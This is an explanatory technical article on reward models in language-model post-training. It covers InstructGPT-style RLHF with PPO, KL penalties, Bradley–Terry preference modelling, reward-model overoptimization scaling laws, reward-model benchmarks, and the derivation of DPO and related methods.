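# Reward models in language-model training, from PPO through DPO to verifier-based reinforcement learning

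## What a reward model is and where it sits in training

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores another model's outputs so that training can make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers of large language models use reward models in post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant.

Before that, pretraining adjusts the model's parameters to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base correctly continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model,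 names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect questions with good answers and train the model to predict the answers, using the same next-token loss as in pretraining but computed only on the answer tokens. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT followed, was fine-tuned on roughly 10,000 such examples. This teaches the question-and-answer format well. But the model is trained only to predict the next token of answers somebody has already chosen, so it gets no information about which of two whole answers is better or which answers to avoid.

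That information comes from the next stage, which optimizes the model against some signal of quality. For InstructGPT, the signal was a reward model, which OpenAI trained on human comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to push the language model towards answers that the reward model scored highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Reinforcement learning long used a small share of training compute. Even DeepSeek R1, the 2025 model that popularized reinforcement learning for step-by-step reasoning, used about 147,000 GPU-hours for it, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. According to Lambert, the share has grown considerably since then.

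### One prompt, two answers

Another of Lambert's prompts is "Help, I have to give a presentation tomorrow and I'm panicking." A blunt answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. A warmer answer acknowledges the stress and suggests one practice run and one or two points for the audience to remember.

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy maps a situation to a probability distribution over actions. Here the situation is the prompt and the action is a complete answer. An answer that the training software samples from the policy is a *rollout* (for a model that uses tools, the rollout is the entire sequence of actions). A *reward function* is anything that returns a score for an output. Suppose it gives a warm answer a score of 1 and a blunt answer a score of 0. The algorithm then changes the policy's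 parameters to make the tokens of the warm answer more probable, samples again from the changed policy, and repeats. In the usual setup, one score covers the whole answer and does not show which sentences raised or lowered it.

In textbook reinforcement learning, the reward function is a fixed part of the environment. Lambert's example is a thermostat that earns a point whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, a rule anyone could write as a line of code. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a good reply to a nervous speaker, so RLHF learns the reward function from people's choices between answers. A reward function learned from data is called a *reward model*. The standard form, the scalar reward model, is a language model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned one, with an added output layer that produces a single number.

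A learned score only approximates what people want, and a policy can be optimized for it too much. Lambert uses the term over-optimization for when a model learns so much from a given reward that its performance elsewhere drops. The traditional safeguard combines a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, with a measure of how far the policy has moved from it, called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is estimated by sampling many answers from the policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the reference model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios.

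Suppose the two answers above are the only possible ones, the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.9 for the warm answer and 0.1 for the blunt one. The KL divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), about 0.37. (Swapping the two models, so that the samples come from the reference model, gives 0.51, so KL divergence is not a true distance.) Many recipes multiply the KL divergence by a coefficient β and subtract the result from the reward. With β at 0.5, the move from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the average reward by 0.4 and the penalty by 0.18, so the reward after the penalty goes up. Moving from 0.9 to 0.99 would add only 0.09 to the average reward and another 0.13 to the penalty, so the reward after the penalty would go down. A larger β would stop the policy sooner.

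Even the KL penalty has become optional. In *Lecture 10* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert notes that the 2026 recipe for GLM-5 removes the penalty and that Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to K3 have no reference model. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, Lambert and colleagues found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they set the penalty's coefficient, β, to zero.

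### Essential, optional, back again

Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the March announcement of a post-training library with three million downloads a month, says that reward models "looked essential in PPO, became optional in DPO, and came back as verifiers".

Early RLHF used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). Hugging Face lists the parts of a PPO setup as a policy, a reference model, a learned reward model, sampled rollouts and a training loop. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, so it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) came next. Its reward is a judgement of correctness, typically in mathematics, code or tool use, made by a *verifier*, which can be a program or another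 model. RLVR brought back rollouts and the need to score them, but Hugging Face notes that the returning reward models "could be deterministic functions rather than learned models". It concludes from these changes that software should have few abstractions, because the next shift will break them.

Reinforcement learning needs a numerical reward for each rollout. DPO removed that need, and RLVR brought it back. It is less clear whether the source of that reward is still a reward model, and what kind of thing it is.

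The source of a reward and the algorithm that optimizes it are separate choices. *Tulu 3* (2024), which gave RLVR its name, used PPO with rewards from a verification program. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, a variant of PPO that needs fewer training resources and compares each output with others sampled for the same prompt. GRPO's scores came at first from a reward model, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025). Hugging Face's phrase "RLVR-style methods such as GRPO" therefore pairs a kind of reward with an optimizer that works just as well with other kinds.

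### Four distinctions inside "learned or deterministic"

Other sources share Hugging Face's contrast between "deterministic" and "learned". *Tulu 3* describes its verifier as a deterministic function that replaces the reward model, and a 2025 survey, *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model*, defines RLVR by "deterministic, programmatically checkable reward signals". In ordinary technical usage, however, a deterministic function returns the same output for the same input, so the opposite of "deterministic" is "random", while the opposite of "learned" is "written by hand as code". The contrast also often implies at least two other properties without mentioning them.

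A reward function can be learned from data or written as code. Lambert contrasts a prompt asking for the sum of all primes below 20 with one asking for an explanation of opportunity cost. For the first, a few lines of code can extract the final answer and compare it with 77. Scoring the second means judging clarity, accuracy and helpfulness, for which developers have to rely on learned preferences. A general-purpose language model that is only prompted to grade answers also counts as learned, since its judgement comes from training data.

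A scalar reward model with frozen weights is both learned and deterministic. It reads the text once and computes its score without sampling, so it gives the same text the same score every time, apart from rounding differences between machines or batches.

**With or without a reference answer.** The check on the primes needs the reference answer, 77. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) writes the reward as r(o, a), a score for output o given reference answer a. The survey just quoted writes v(p, y), a function of only the prompt and the output. The choice affected the method's name. Lambert, who worked on *Tulu 3*, recalls that RLVR was originally going to be called "RL with Ground Truth rewards". That label fits poorly where many answers are correct. A function that computes Fibonacci numbers can be written in many ways, and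 unit tests (small programs that run the code on known inputs and check the results) will pass all the correct ones without a reference solution.

A reward function, whether a learned model or code, can stay fixed during training or be updated. In the 2017 Atari experiments by Christiano and colleagues, from which modern RLHF descends, people compared short clips of an agent's play. The reward model kept learning from those comparisons while the agent trained to maximize the reward model's scores. InstructGPT instead trains the reward model first, then optimizes the language model against it. Reward code can also change mid-run, for example when an engineer repairs a faulty test. Even a deterministic reward function can therefore score the same output differently after an update.

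Four common reward functions fall out like this:

| Reward function | Origin | Same output, same score? | Reference answer | During training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen scalar reward model | learned | yes, up to rounding | none | fixed |
| String match | code | yes | required | fixed |
| Flaky unit test | code | no | none, only expected results for chosen inputs | fixed unless someone repairs it |
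| Sampled judge model | learned | no | optional | usually fixed |

Only the string match is a deterministic function that is not learned. The frozen reward model and the flaky test don't fit neatly into a two-way split, because each has only one of these two properties.

A flaky test passes or fails at random even when the code hasn't changed. A test that compares the printed order of a Python set of strings can be flaky because Python randomizes string hashes each time it starts. Flaky tests account for 2 to 16% of test failures in large software projects, according to research cited in *AgentAssay* (2026). They also appear in training data. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a software-engineering agent whose reward is 1 if its final patch passes held-out tests and 0 otherwise. Their method assumes that rerunning a sequence of actions gives the same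 result, so they reran each candidate task from SWE-Gym, a public collection of programming tasks, three times and discarded the 6.8% that gave inconsistent results.

Even when the tests are sound, the reward can be random if the software that runs them fails. A patch gets a reward of 1 only if a container (an isolated software environment) starts, runs the tests and returns the result. *SWE-Master* (2026) warns that container failures unrelated to the policy's behaviour add noise to training unless the software handles them separately.

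Judge models are random for a more basic reason. A judge model is a language model that writes an assessment before giving a score, and it normally generates this text by sampling, so a second run may produce a different assessment and a different verdict. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open models as judges three times each with identical prompts and settings. On MT-Bench, where the judge picks the better of two conversations or declares a tie, the most consistent model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict on all three runs only 61.3% of the time. Reinforcement learning often needs a score for a single answer, and these scores also vary. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), which drew ten ratings for each response, at least one rating in five differed from the most frequent one.

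*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) reports less inconsistency in two older OpenAI models. Over 50 trials per question, an average of 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority, while the median question had a rate of 4 to 6%. The study used only 29 questions, with pairs of answers chosen to be close in quality. The trials also shuffled which answer came first, so some of the variation may come from a preference for the first position rather than sampling noise.

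Yagubyan found that turning off sampling reduced the inconsistency but didn't remove it, which is plausible for models behind a commercial interface, where batching and rounding can still vary. Haldar and Hockenmaier argue that turning off sampling also makes judges agree less with humans. Their evidence for this is thin on SummaC, a benchmark that tests whether a summary is consistent with its source. Accuracy fell by 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points against a typical single run, which is about the size of the run-to-run variation or less. But a majority vote over three sampled runs beat the unsampled judge by 1.4 to 3 points. Some of a random scorer's error averages out over repeated runs, whereas a frozen reward model that overrates an answer will overrate it by the same amount every time.

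## The learned reward model in PPO

When a frozen reward model overrates an answer, reinforcement learning trains the policy to give that answer more often. The damage depends on where the score comes from and how far training pushes the policy towards high scores. InstructGPT is a good case to follow step by step because *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) reports most of its settings.

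### From comparisons to a score

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons, and the 33,000 prompts gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million (fewer once OpenAI had dropped the ties). Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues had earlier tried asking for grades instead, in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), and found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while comparisons were almost as useful.

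The reward model has to turn these pairs into one number per answer. It does this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each answer to a prompt has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one will beat the other. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that a person perceives each answer's score with random noise added and picks the answer whose noisy score is higher. If the noise is independent for each answer and follows a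 standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the probabilities are exactly those above.

That derivation makes the strong assumption that disagreement between people is noise around one shared score. If half the labelers always choose the warm answer to the nervous speaker and half the blunt one, the best fit gives both answers the same score, and the policy learns neither group's preference.

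The loss for one pair is −ln P, where P is the probability the reward model gave to the labeler's choice. Suppose the model scores the warm answer 1.2 and the blunt one 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers the warm answer is σ(1), about 0.73. If the labeler did prefer it, the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31, and training widens the gap slightly. If the labeler chose the blunt answer, the loss is about 1.31, and training narrows the gap, with a gradient almost three times as large.

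The loss depends only on the difference between two answers' scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.2 produce the same loss as 1.2 and 0.2. OpenAI therefore shifted all the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also doesn't compare answers to different prompts, so an answer that scores 1.2 on one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 0.9 on another.

OpenAI tested whether the reward model had learned only the preferences of the labelers it was trained on by splitting the labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted the unseen group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a single score could not have predicted their choices much better on pairs like these.

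### The PPO loop

In each round of reinforcement learning the policy writes 512 answers, the reward model reads each finished answer and returns a score, and the software subtracts a KL penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward after the penalty is

r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's. Averaged over many rollouts, the logarithm is the KL divergence. InstructGPT used a β of 0.02.

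If a warm answer of 50 tokens scores 1.2 and each token is on average 35% more probable under the policy than under the reference model, the logarithm of the probability ratio grows by about 0.3 per token, or 15 in total. With a coefficient of 0.02, the penalty is 0.3, which leaves a reward of 0.9. A second warm answer scores only 1.1, but the policy has moved less to produce it and the logarithm is 5. Its penalty is 0.1, so its reward is 1.0, higher than the first answer's. On a single rollout the logarithm can be negative, which turns the penalty into a small bonus.

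This maximization problem has an exact solution, which DPO later used, but computing it directly would require a sum over every possible answer. PPO approaches it in small steps. It first has to judge whether 0.9 is a good result for this prompt, so it uses a *value model*, which reads a partial answer and predicts the reward still to come. If the value model predicted 0.6, the rollout did better than usual and PPO makes its tokens more probable, whereas if it predicted 1.1, PPO makes them less probable. Comparing the reward with the prediction also corrects for arbitrary differences in score between prompts.

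PPO then limits the size of each step. OpenAI split every batch of 512 rollouts into eight smaller ones and updated the policy after each, so by the last update the policy differed slightly from the one that had written the answers. With InstructGPT's clip ratio of 0.2, once a good token's probability has risen by 20% since sampling, say from 0.20 to 0.24, raising it further no longer improves the objective. Likewise, once the probability of a token in a bad rollout has fallen by 20%, lowering it further brings no improvement.

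| Model | What it does | Do its weights change during PPO? | Size in InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | writes the rollouts | yes | 1.3, 6 or 175 billion parameters |
| Reference model | supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty | no | same as the policy |
| Reward model | scores each finished answer | no | 6 billion |
| Value model | predicts the reward still to come | yes | 6 billion |

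For the largest policy, this adds up to 362 billion parameters, and fewer than half of them belong to the model OpenAI wanted to improve. A 175-billion-parameter reward model might have predicted preferences better, but Ouyang and colleagues found that its training was less stable, and a value model of the same size would have increased the compute needed much further. In preliminary tests, the 6-billion-parameter reward model led to equally strong policies.

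### Scores for answers nobody has read

InstructGPT's policy generated 256,000 rollouts during training, about eight for each prompt. Nearly all of them were new texts, so labels on earlier answers could not be applied to them directly. A learned reward model seemed essential because it could generalize from a fixed set of labels to score any number of new answers, using one forward pass for each.

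The argument for a learned reward model is older than RLHF for language models. Christiano and colleagues wanted to train agents that needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, too much for people to judge directly, so they trained a reward model on human comparisons of clips one or two seconds long. Each comparison took a person three to five seconds. With 700 comparisons, simulated robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. Results were weaker on seven Atari games, where agents trained with 5,500 comparisons learned a good deal on most games but often fell short of ordinary reinforcement learning. The method also worked for tasks with no existing reward function. One simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

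Two years later, Ziegler and colleagues applied the idea to the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, training their policies on two million rollouts. About 5,000 human comparisons, or one for every 400 rollouts, were enough to teach the model to continue a text in a positive or vividly descriptive style. People preferred the result to the original model's text 86% of the time.

Summarization took 60,000 comparisons and went less well. The policies became what the paper calls "smart copiers", which copied whole sentences from the source but skipped the irrelevant opening. Labelers preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to a copy of the source's first three sentences. One possible reason is that some labelers judged accuracy quickly by checking whether the summary was copied. If so, the reward model correctly learned the labelers' shortcut, and predicting their choices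 more accurately would not have fixed the copying.

InstructGPT moved from single tasks to the range of requests customers typed into OpenAI's interface. Labelers preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. After PPO, however, the models did worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks of reading comprehension and translation.

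### When a higher score means a worse answer

None of these experiments measured how far one can optimize a policy against a reward model before the policy's answers get worse. Measuring this would take a huge number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human labelers with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they treated as the "gold" standard. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

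They optimized in two ways. One was PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy alone, draws n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases the gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score went on rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the fitted curves are

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

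R is the gain in gold score, and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty coefficient). The first curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and reaches zero at about 2.7 times that distance, so it falls off more gently. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, best-of-n would peak at a KL divergence of 4, which means choosing among roughly 150 answers.

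Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 before running the experiment up to n = 60,000, where the formula still held.

One of their prompts, the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", shows the effect with a very small proxy of 12 million parameters. The best of 10 answers by proxy score is "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 is a sentence about a tornado, which scores 0.90 on the proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. The best of 30,000 is a pothole, which scores 0.95 on the proxy and 0.55 on the gold model, higher than the sponge on both. The gold model is also learned, and the curves don't include its error relative to human judgments.

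Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in gold score to answers unlike anything in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Random error in the proxy can't explain the decline alone. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise with the same variance as the gold score, half of every gain in proxy score would be real, so the gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall.

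With 1.2-billion-parameter policies and the same 90,000 comparisons, β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so the gold score peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, one value of α fitted every reward model size. Policy size mattered less, though the comparison covers only two sizes. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from the reward model than a 1.2-billion one, but its gold score peaked at about the same KL divergence.

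More labels helped as well. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons improved results, but repeating the same ones four times made no difference. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites this remaining gap as motivation for trying to measure how much overoptimization limits achievable performance. Training without a reward model doesn't avoid overoptimization either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score.

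### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

The KL penalty is the usual defence against overoptimizing the reward model, but Gao and colleagues found that it helped surprisingly little. Policies trained with the penalty followed the same curve of gold score against KL divergence as policies trained without it, but stopped sooner. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score without improving the gold score. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. If it holds, the penalty amounts to early stopping, which is useful only to someone who knows where the gold score peaks, and the proxy score doesn't show where that is.

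Ouyang and colleagues tested a stronger KL penalty on the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model, raising β to 2.0, a hundred times the default. The model's performance losses on public benchmarks remained, and its reward dropped sharply. Mixing ordinary pretraining text into the PPO updates largely fixed the losses.

Averaging several reward models partly cancels the errors they don't share. Christiano and colleagues used three, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons, and asked people about the clips on which the three disagreed most. On some tasks, choosing clips this way made the results worse. When they removed the ensemble, they also switched to random clips, so their test can't isolate the effect of averaging. Averaging also can't remove an error that every model learned from the same labels, such as giving high scores to copied sentences.

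Collecting fresh labels during training has the strongest evidence behind it. When Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons only at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Ziegler and colleagues retrained their reward model 19 times during a run, using new comparisons of the current policy's output. For summaries of Reddit posts, people preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on the original model's text. Retraining made no difference for the simpler style tasks.

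Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate how much k rounds of relabeling would help. If α and β stay the same in every round and the distances add up, the gold score rises by β × d × ln k. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would then give about 2.4 times the gain of one. This estimate is unlikely to hold in practice, because Gao and colleagues didn't test it, the formula must fail for large k, and relabeling doesn't reduce the losses from random error. Relabeling also brings back the labeling cost that the reward model was meant to avoid. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons came from the supervised fine-tuned models and only some from the PPO policies.

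### Does a good benchmark score make a good reward?

Developers who take a ready-made reward model usually pick it by accuracy, meaning the share of answer pairs it ranks correctly. *RewardBench* (2024) made this a standard test, using prompts on chat, reasoning and safety, each paired with a preferred and a rejected answer. But later that year, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* reported that among the top models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse results after RLHF.

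*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, built from 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so random guessing scores 25%. A small set of questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow, tests whether the model scores every right answer above every wrong one without strongly preferring some right answers over others. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark. The best was a scalar reward model from Skywork with 8 billion parameters, which averaged 84.1%, compared with 79.5% for Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a judge model.

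All 21 top models did worst on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u", where even the Skywork model scored only 66.3%. A few lines of code can check whether a response follows that instruction, and Malik and colleagues used such code to build this part of the benchmark.

RewardBench 2 reports that reward models' scores on its benchmark correlate strongly with their results in best-of-n sampling, but calls the scores only a "helpful signal" for PPO. The difference makes sense because best-of-n uses only the ranking of the answers, while PPO also uses the distances between their scores.

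Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why the distances between rewards matter. Suppose a policy writes two kinds of answer equally often, one slightly better than the other, and almost never writes gibberish. One reward model gives the two answers 0.81 and 0.80 and gives gibberish −1. It ranks all three correctly, but nearly every rollout gets the same reward, so PPO has very little signal to learn from. A second model that gives the two answers 0.9 and 0.1 produces 6,400 times the variance in reward. Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3. Other things being equal, the minimum time is about 19 times as long with the first model as with the second.

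They show that, in the extreme case, a perfectly accurate reward model can improve the true reward arbitrarily slowly while an almost entirely inaccurate one does better. The proof assumes exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate parameter for every possible answer. But their experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters gave similar results, and in some of them a proxy worked better than the true reward. Christiano and colleagues had found something similar in 2017, when robots trained with 1,400 simulated comparisons did slightly better than those trained with the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier for behaviour that usually led to success.

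This argument is about speed, and accuracy still matters. An inaccurate reward model with widely spread scores will move the policy quickly, possibly in the wrong direction. Gao's curves show that optimizing against an imperfect reward model can eventually make the policy's true performance worse.

Variance also depends on the policy. If the policy in the example wrote gibberish half the time, the first reward model would separate its rollouts very well. The same reward model can therefore train one policy well and another poorly, and a leaderboard that tests the reward model alone can't show this. Malik and colleagues found a related problem in their PPO experiments, where results could drop significantly if the reward model and the policy came from different model families. A benchmark can rule out bad reward models, but choosing between two good ones requires a trial run with the policy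 being trained.

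## How direct preference optimization removes the reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the choice between reward models by training the policy directly on the human comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* from the exact solution to PPO's KL-penalized objective.

### From reward to policy and back

For one prompt x, the objective is the average, over answers y that the policy writes, of

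r(x, y) − β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

A reward r equals β × ln(e^(r/β)), so it can move inside the logarithm:

−β × ln(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β)))

The denominator gives every answer a positive weight. These weights don't add up to 1, but dividing each by their sum, Z(x), turns them into a probability distribution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The objective then equals β × ln Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of the policy from π*. Training can't change Z(x), and a KL divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so the best possible policy is π*.

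In the earlier example of the warm and blunt answers to the nervous speaker, the rewards are 1 and 0, each answer has a reference probability of 0.5, and β is 0.5. The warm answer's weight is 0.5 × e², or about 3.69, and the blunt answer's is 0.5. The weights sum to 4.19, so the optimal policy gives the warm answer a probability of 0.88. This is why raising its probability from 0.5 to 0.9 increased the reward after the penalty, and raising it further to 0.99 lowered it.

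Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so it is easy to compute when there are only two. But Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, according to Zeng and colleagues, which allows roughly 10^255 different answers of 50 tokens, and the sum also includes answers of every other length.

Rafailov and colleagues got around this by solving the formula for the reward:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × ln Z(x)

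The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β × ln Z(x), so it cancels. What remains are probabilities that a language model can compute in one pass over each answer. Putting the policy in place of the unknown π* gives the DPO loss for a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l:

−ln σ(β × ln(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β × ln(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)))

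This is the usual loss for training a reward model, with β × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) in place of the score. Rafailov and colleagues call this quantity the *implicit reward*. Training fits the implicit reward to the comparisons, and the trained model is already the optimal policy for that reward, so no reinforcement learning step is needed.

Suppose β is 0.1 and, after some training, the logarithm of the ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's is +2 for the preferred answer and −1 for the rejected one. The preferred answer is then about 7.4 times as probable as under the reference model, and the rejected one about 0.37 times as probable. Multiplying the logarithms by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.1. The margin between them is 0.3, which gives a predicted probability of 0.57 that a person would choose the preferred answer, and a loss of 0.55. At the start of training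 the policy and the reference model are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0, a probability of 0.5 and a loss of 0.69.

A predicted probability of 0.73 requires a margin of 1, and so a gap of 10 between the two log-ratios. If each answer has 50 tokens, the model can reach that gap by making each token of the preferred answer only about 10% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 10% less probable.

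The gradient raises the preferred answer's probability and lowers the rejected one's. Its strength is proportional to the probability that the model gives to the wrong choice, here 0.43, so pairs that the implicit reward ranks wrongly get more weight. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, the language model could degenerate.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two log-ratios. A log-ratio of −5 for the preferred answer and −8 for the rejected one gives the same loss as +2 and −1, although in the first case both answers have become less probable than they were before training. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will write the preferred answer more often.

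Forcing the reward into this form does not, in principle, restrict which preferences DPO can learn. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy, so reward functions that differ only in this way are interchangeable. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, each family of interchangeable reward functions includes one of the required form, the one for which Z(x) is 1.

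### What disappears and what stays

DPO drops PPO's value model, the separate reward model, and sampling during training. For a policy as big as InstructGPT's largest, dropping sampling probably saves the most, because InstructGPT's reward and value models were small by comparison. If all four models in a PPO setup were the same size, DPO would halve their total size by keeping only the policy and the reference model.

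DPO keeps the preference data and the Bradley–Terry model, with its assumption of one shared score. It also keeps the reference model, but since the answers are fixed, developers can compute that model's probabilities once in advance. Ideally, the reference is the model that wrote the answers. If that model isn't available, as is common with public datasets, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune a model on the preferred answers and use that as the reference.

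KTO, a 2024 variant of DPO by Ethayarajh and colleagues, replaces preference pairs with single answers labeled good or bad, such as the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that a chat product collects. It raises the implicit reward of good answers and lowers that of bad ones, relative to a baseline it estimates from the training batch. ORPO, published the same year by Hong, Lee and Thorne, keeps the pairs but drops the reference model. It adds a term to the usual supervised fine-tuning loss on the preferred answer, and this term shrinks as the odds of the preferred answer grow relative to those of the rejected one.

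| | PPO | DPO | KTO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference data | comparisons, for the reward model | pairs | single answers, good or bad | pairs |
| Separate reward model | yes | no | no | no |
| Value model | yes | no | no | no |
| Sampling during training | yes | no | no | no |
| Reference model | usually | yes | yes | no |

### PPO against DPO

Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on models of up to 6 billion parameters, and DPO did better. In a test where a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward for film reviews, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. People chose DPO's summaries over PPO's in 58% of direct comparisons. The dialogue test was weaker because the PPO model they found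 for it did no better than its base model, so they used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough substitute for PPO.

PPO has many settings, and tuning them badly can make DPO look better in a comparison. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu et al., 2024) measured how much the settings matter on APPS, a set of programming problems. After supervised fine-tuning, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% of the introductory problems within five attempts. PPO with a small batch lowered this to 18.0%. PPO reached 44.4% with larger batches, a slowly updated reference model and normalized advantages. An advantage is how far a rollout's reward exceeds the value model's prediction.

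With this tuning, PPO won every comparison in the study. On a dialogue dataset from Anthropic, GPT-4 preferred PPO's answers to DPO's in 42% of cases and DPO's in 30%, with the rest tied. In competitive programming, where each model submitted ten programs chosen from a thousand, the fine-tuned model solved 15.2% of the test problems and PPO raised this to 22.4%. DPO reduced it to zero, and many of its outputs were meaningless fragments of code. But PPO's reward on the programming tasks came from test cases, so this result is not evidence for learned reward models.

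Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect problems with DPO. Suppose there are three possible answers, which the reference model writes with probabilities 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which answer 1 was preferred to answer 2. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever answer 2 has zero probability. A policy that writes answer 1 a tenth of the time and answer 3 the rest therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody has judged answer 3. PPO can't reach this policy, because the KL penalty for writing an answer that the reference model never writes is infinite.

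The example depends heavily on that zero. Language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, and a learned reward model can also overrate an answer unlike any in its data. In practice, the methods differ because PPO applies the penalty to whatever answers the policy generates during training, while DPO computes probabilities only for the answers in its dataset. In a simulation with eight prompts and eight answers, Xu and colleagues found that DPO raised the probability of an answer missing from the data from 0.11 to 0.23, while PPO learned the optimal policy.

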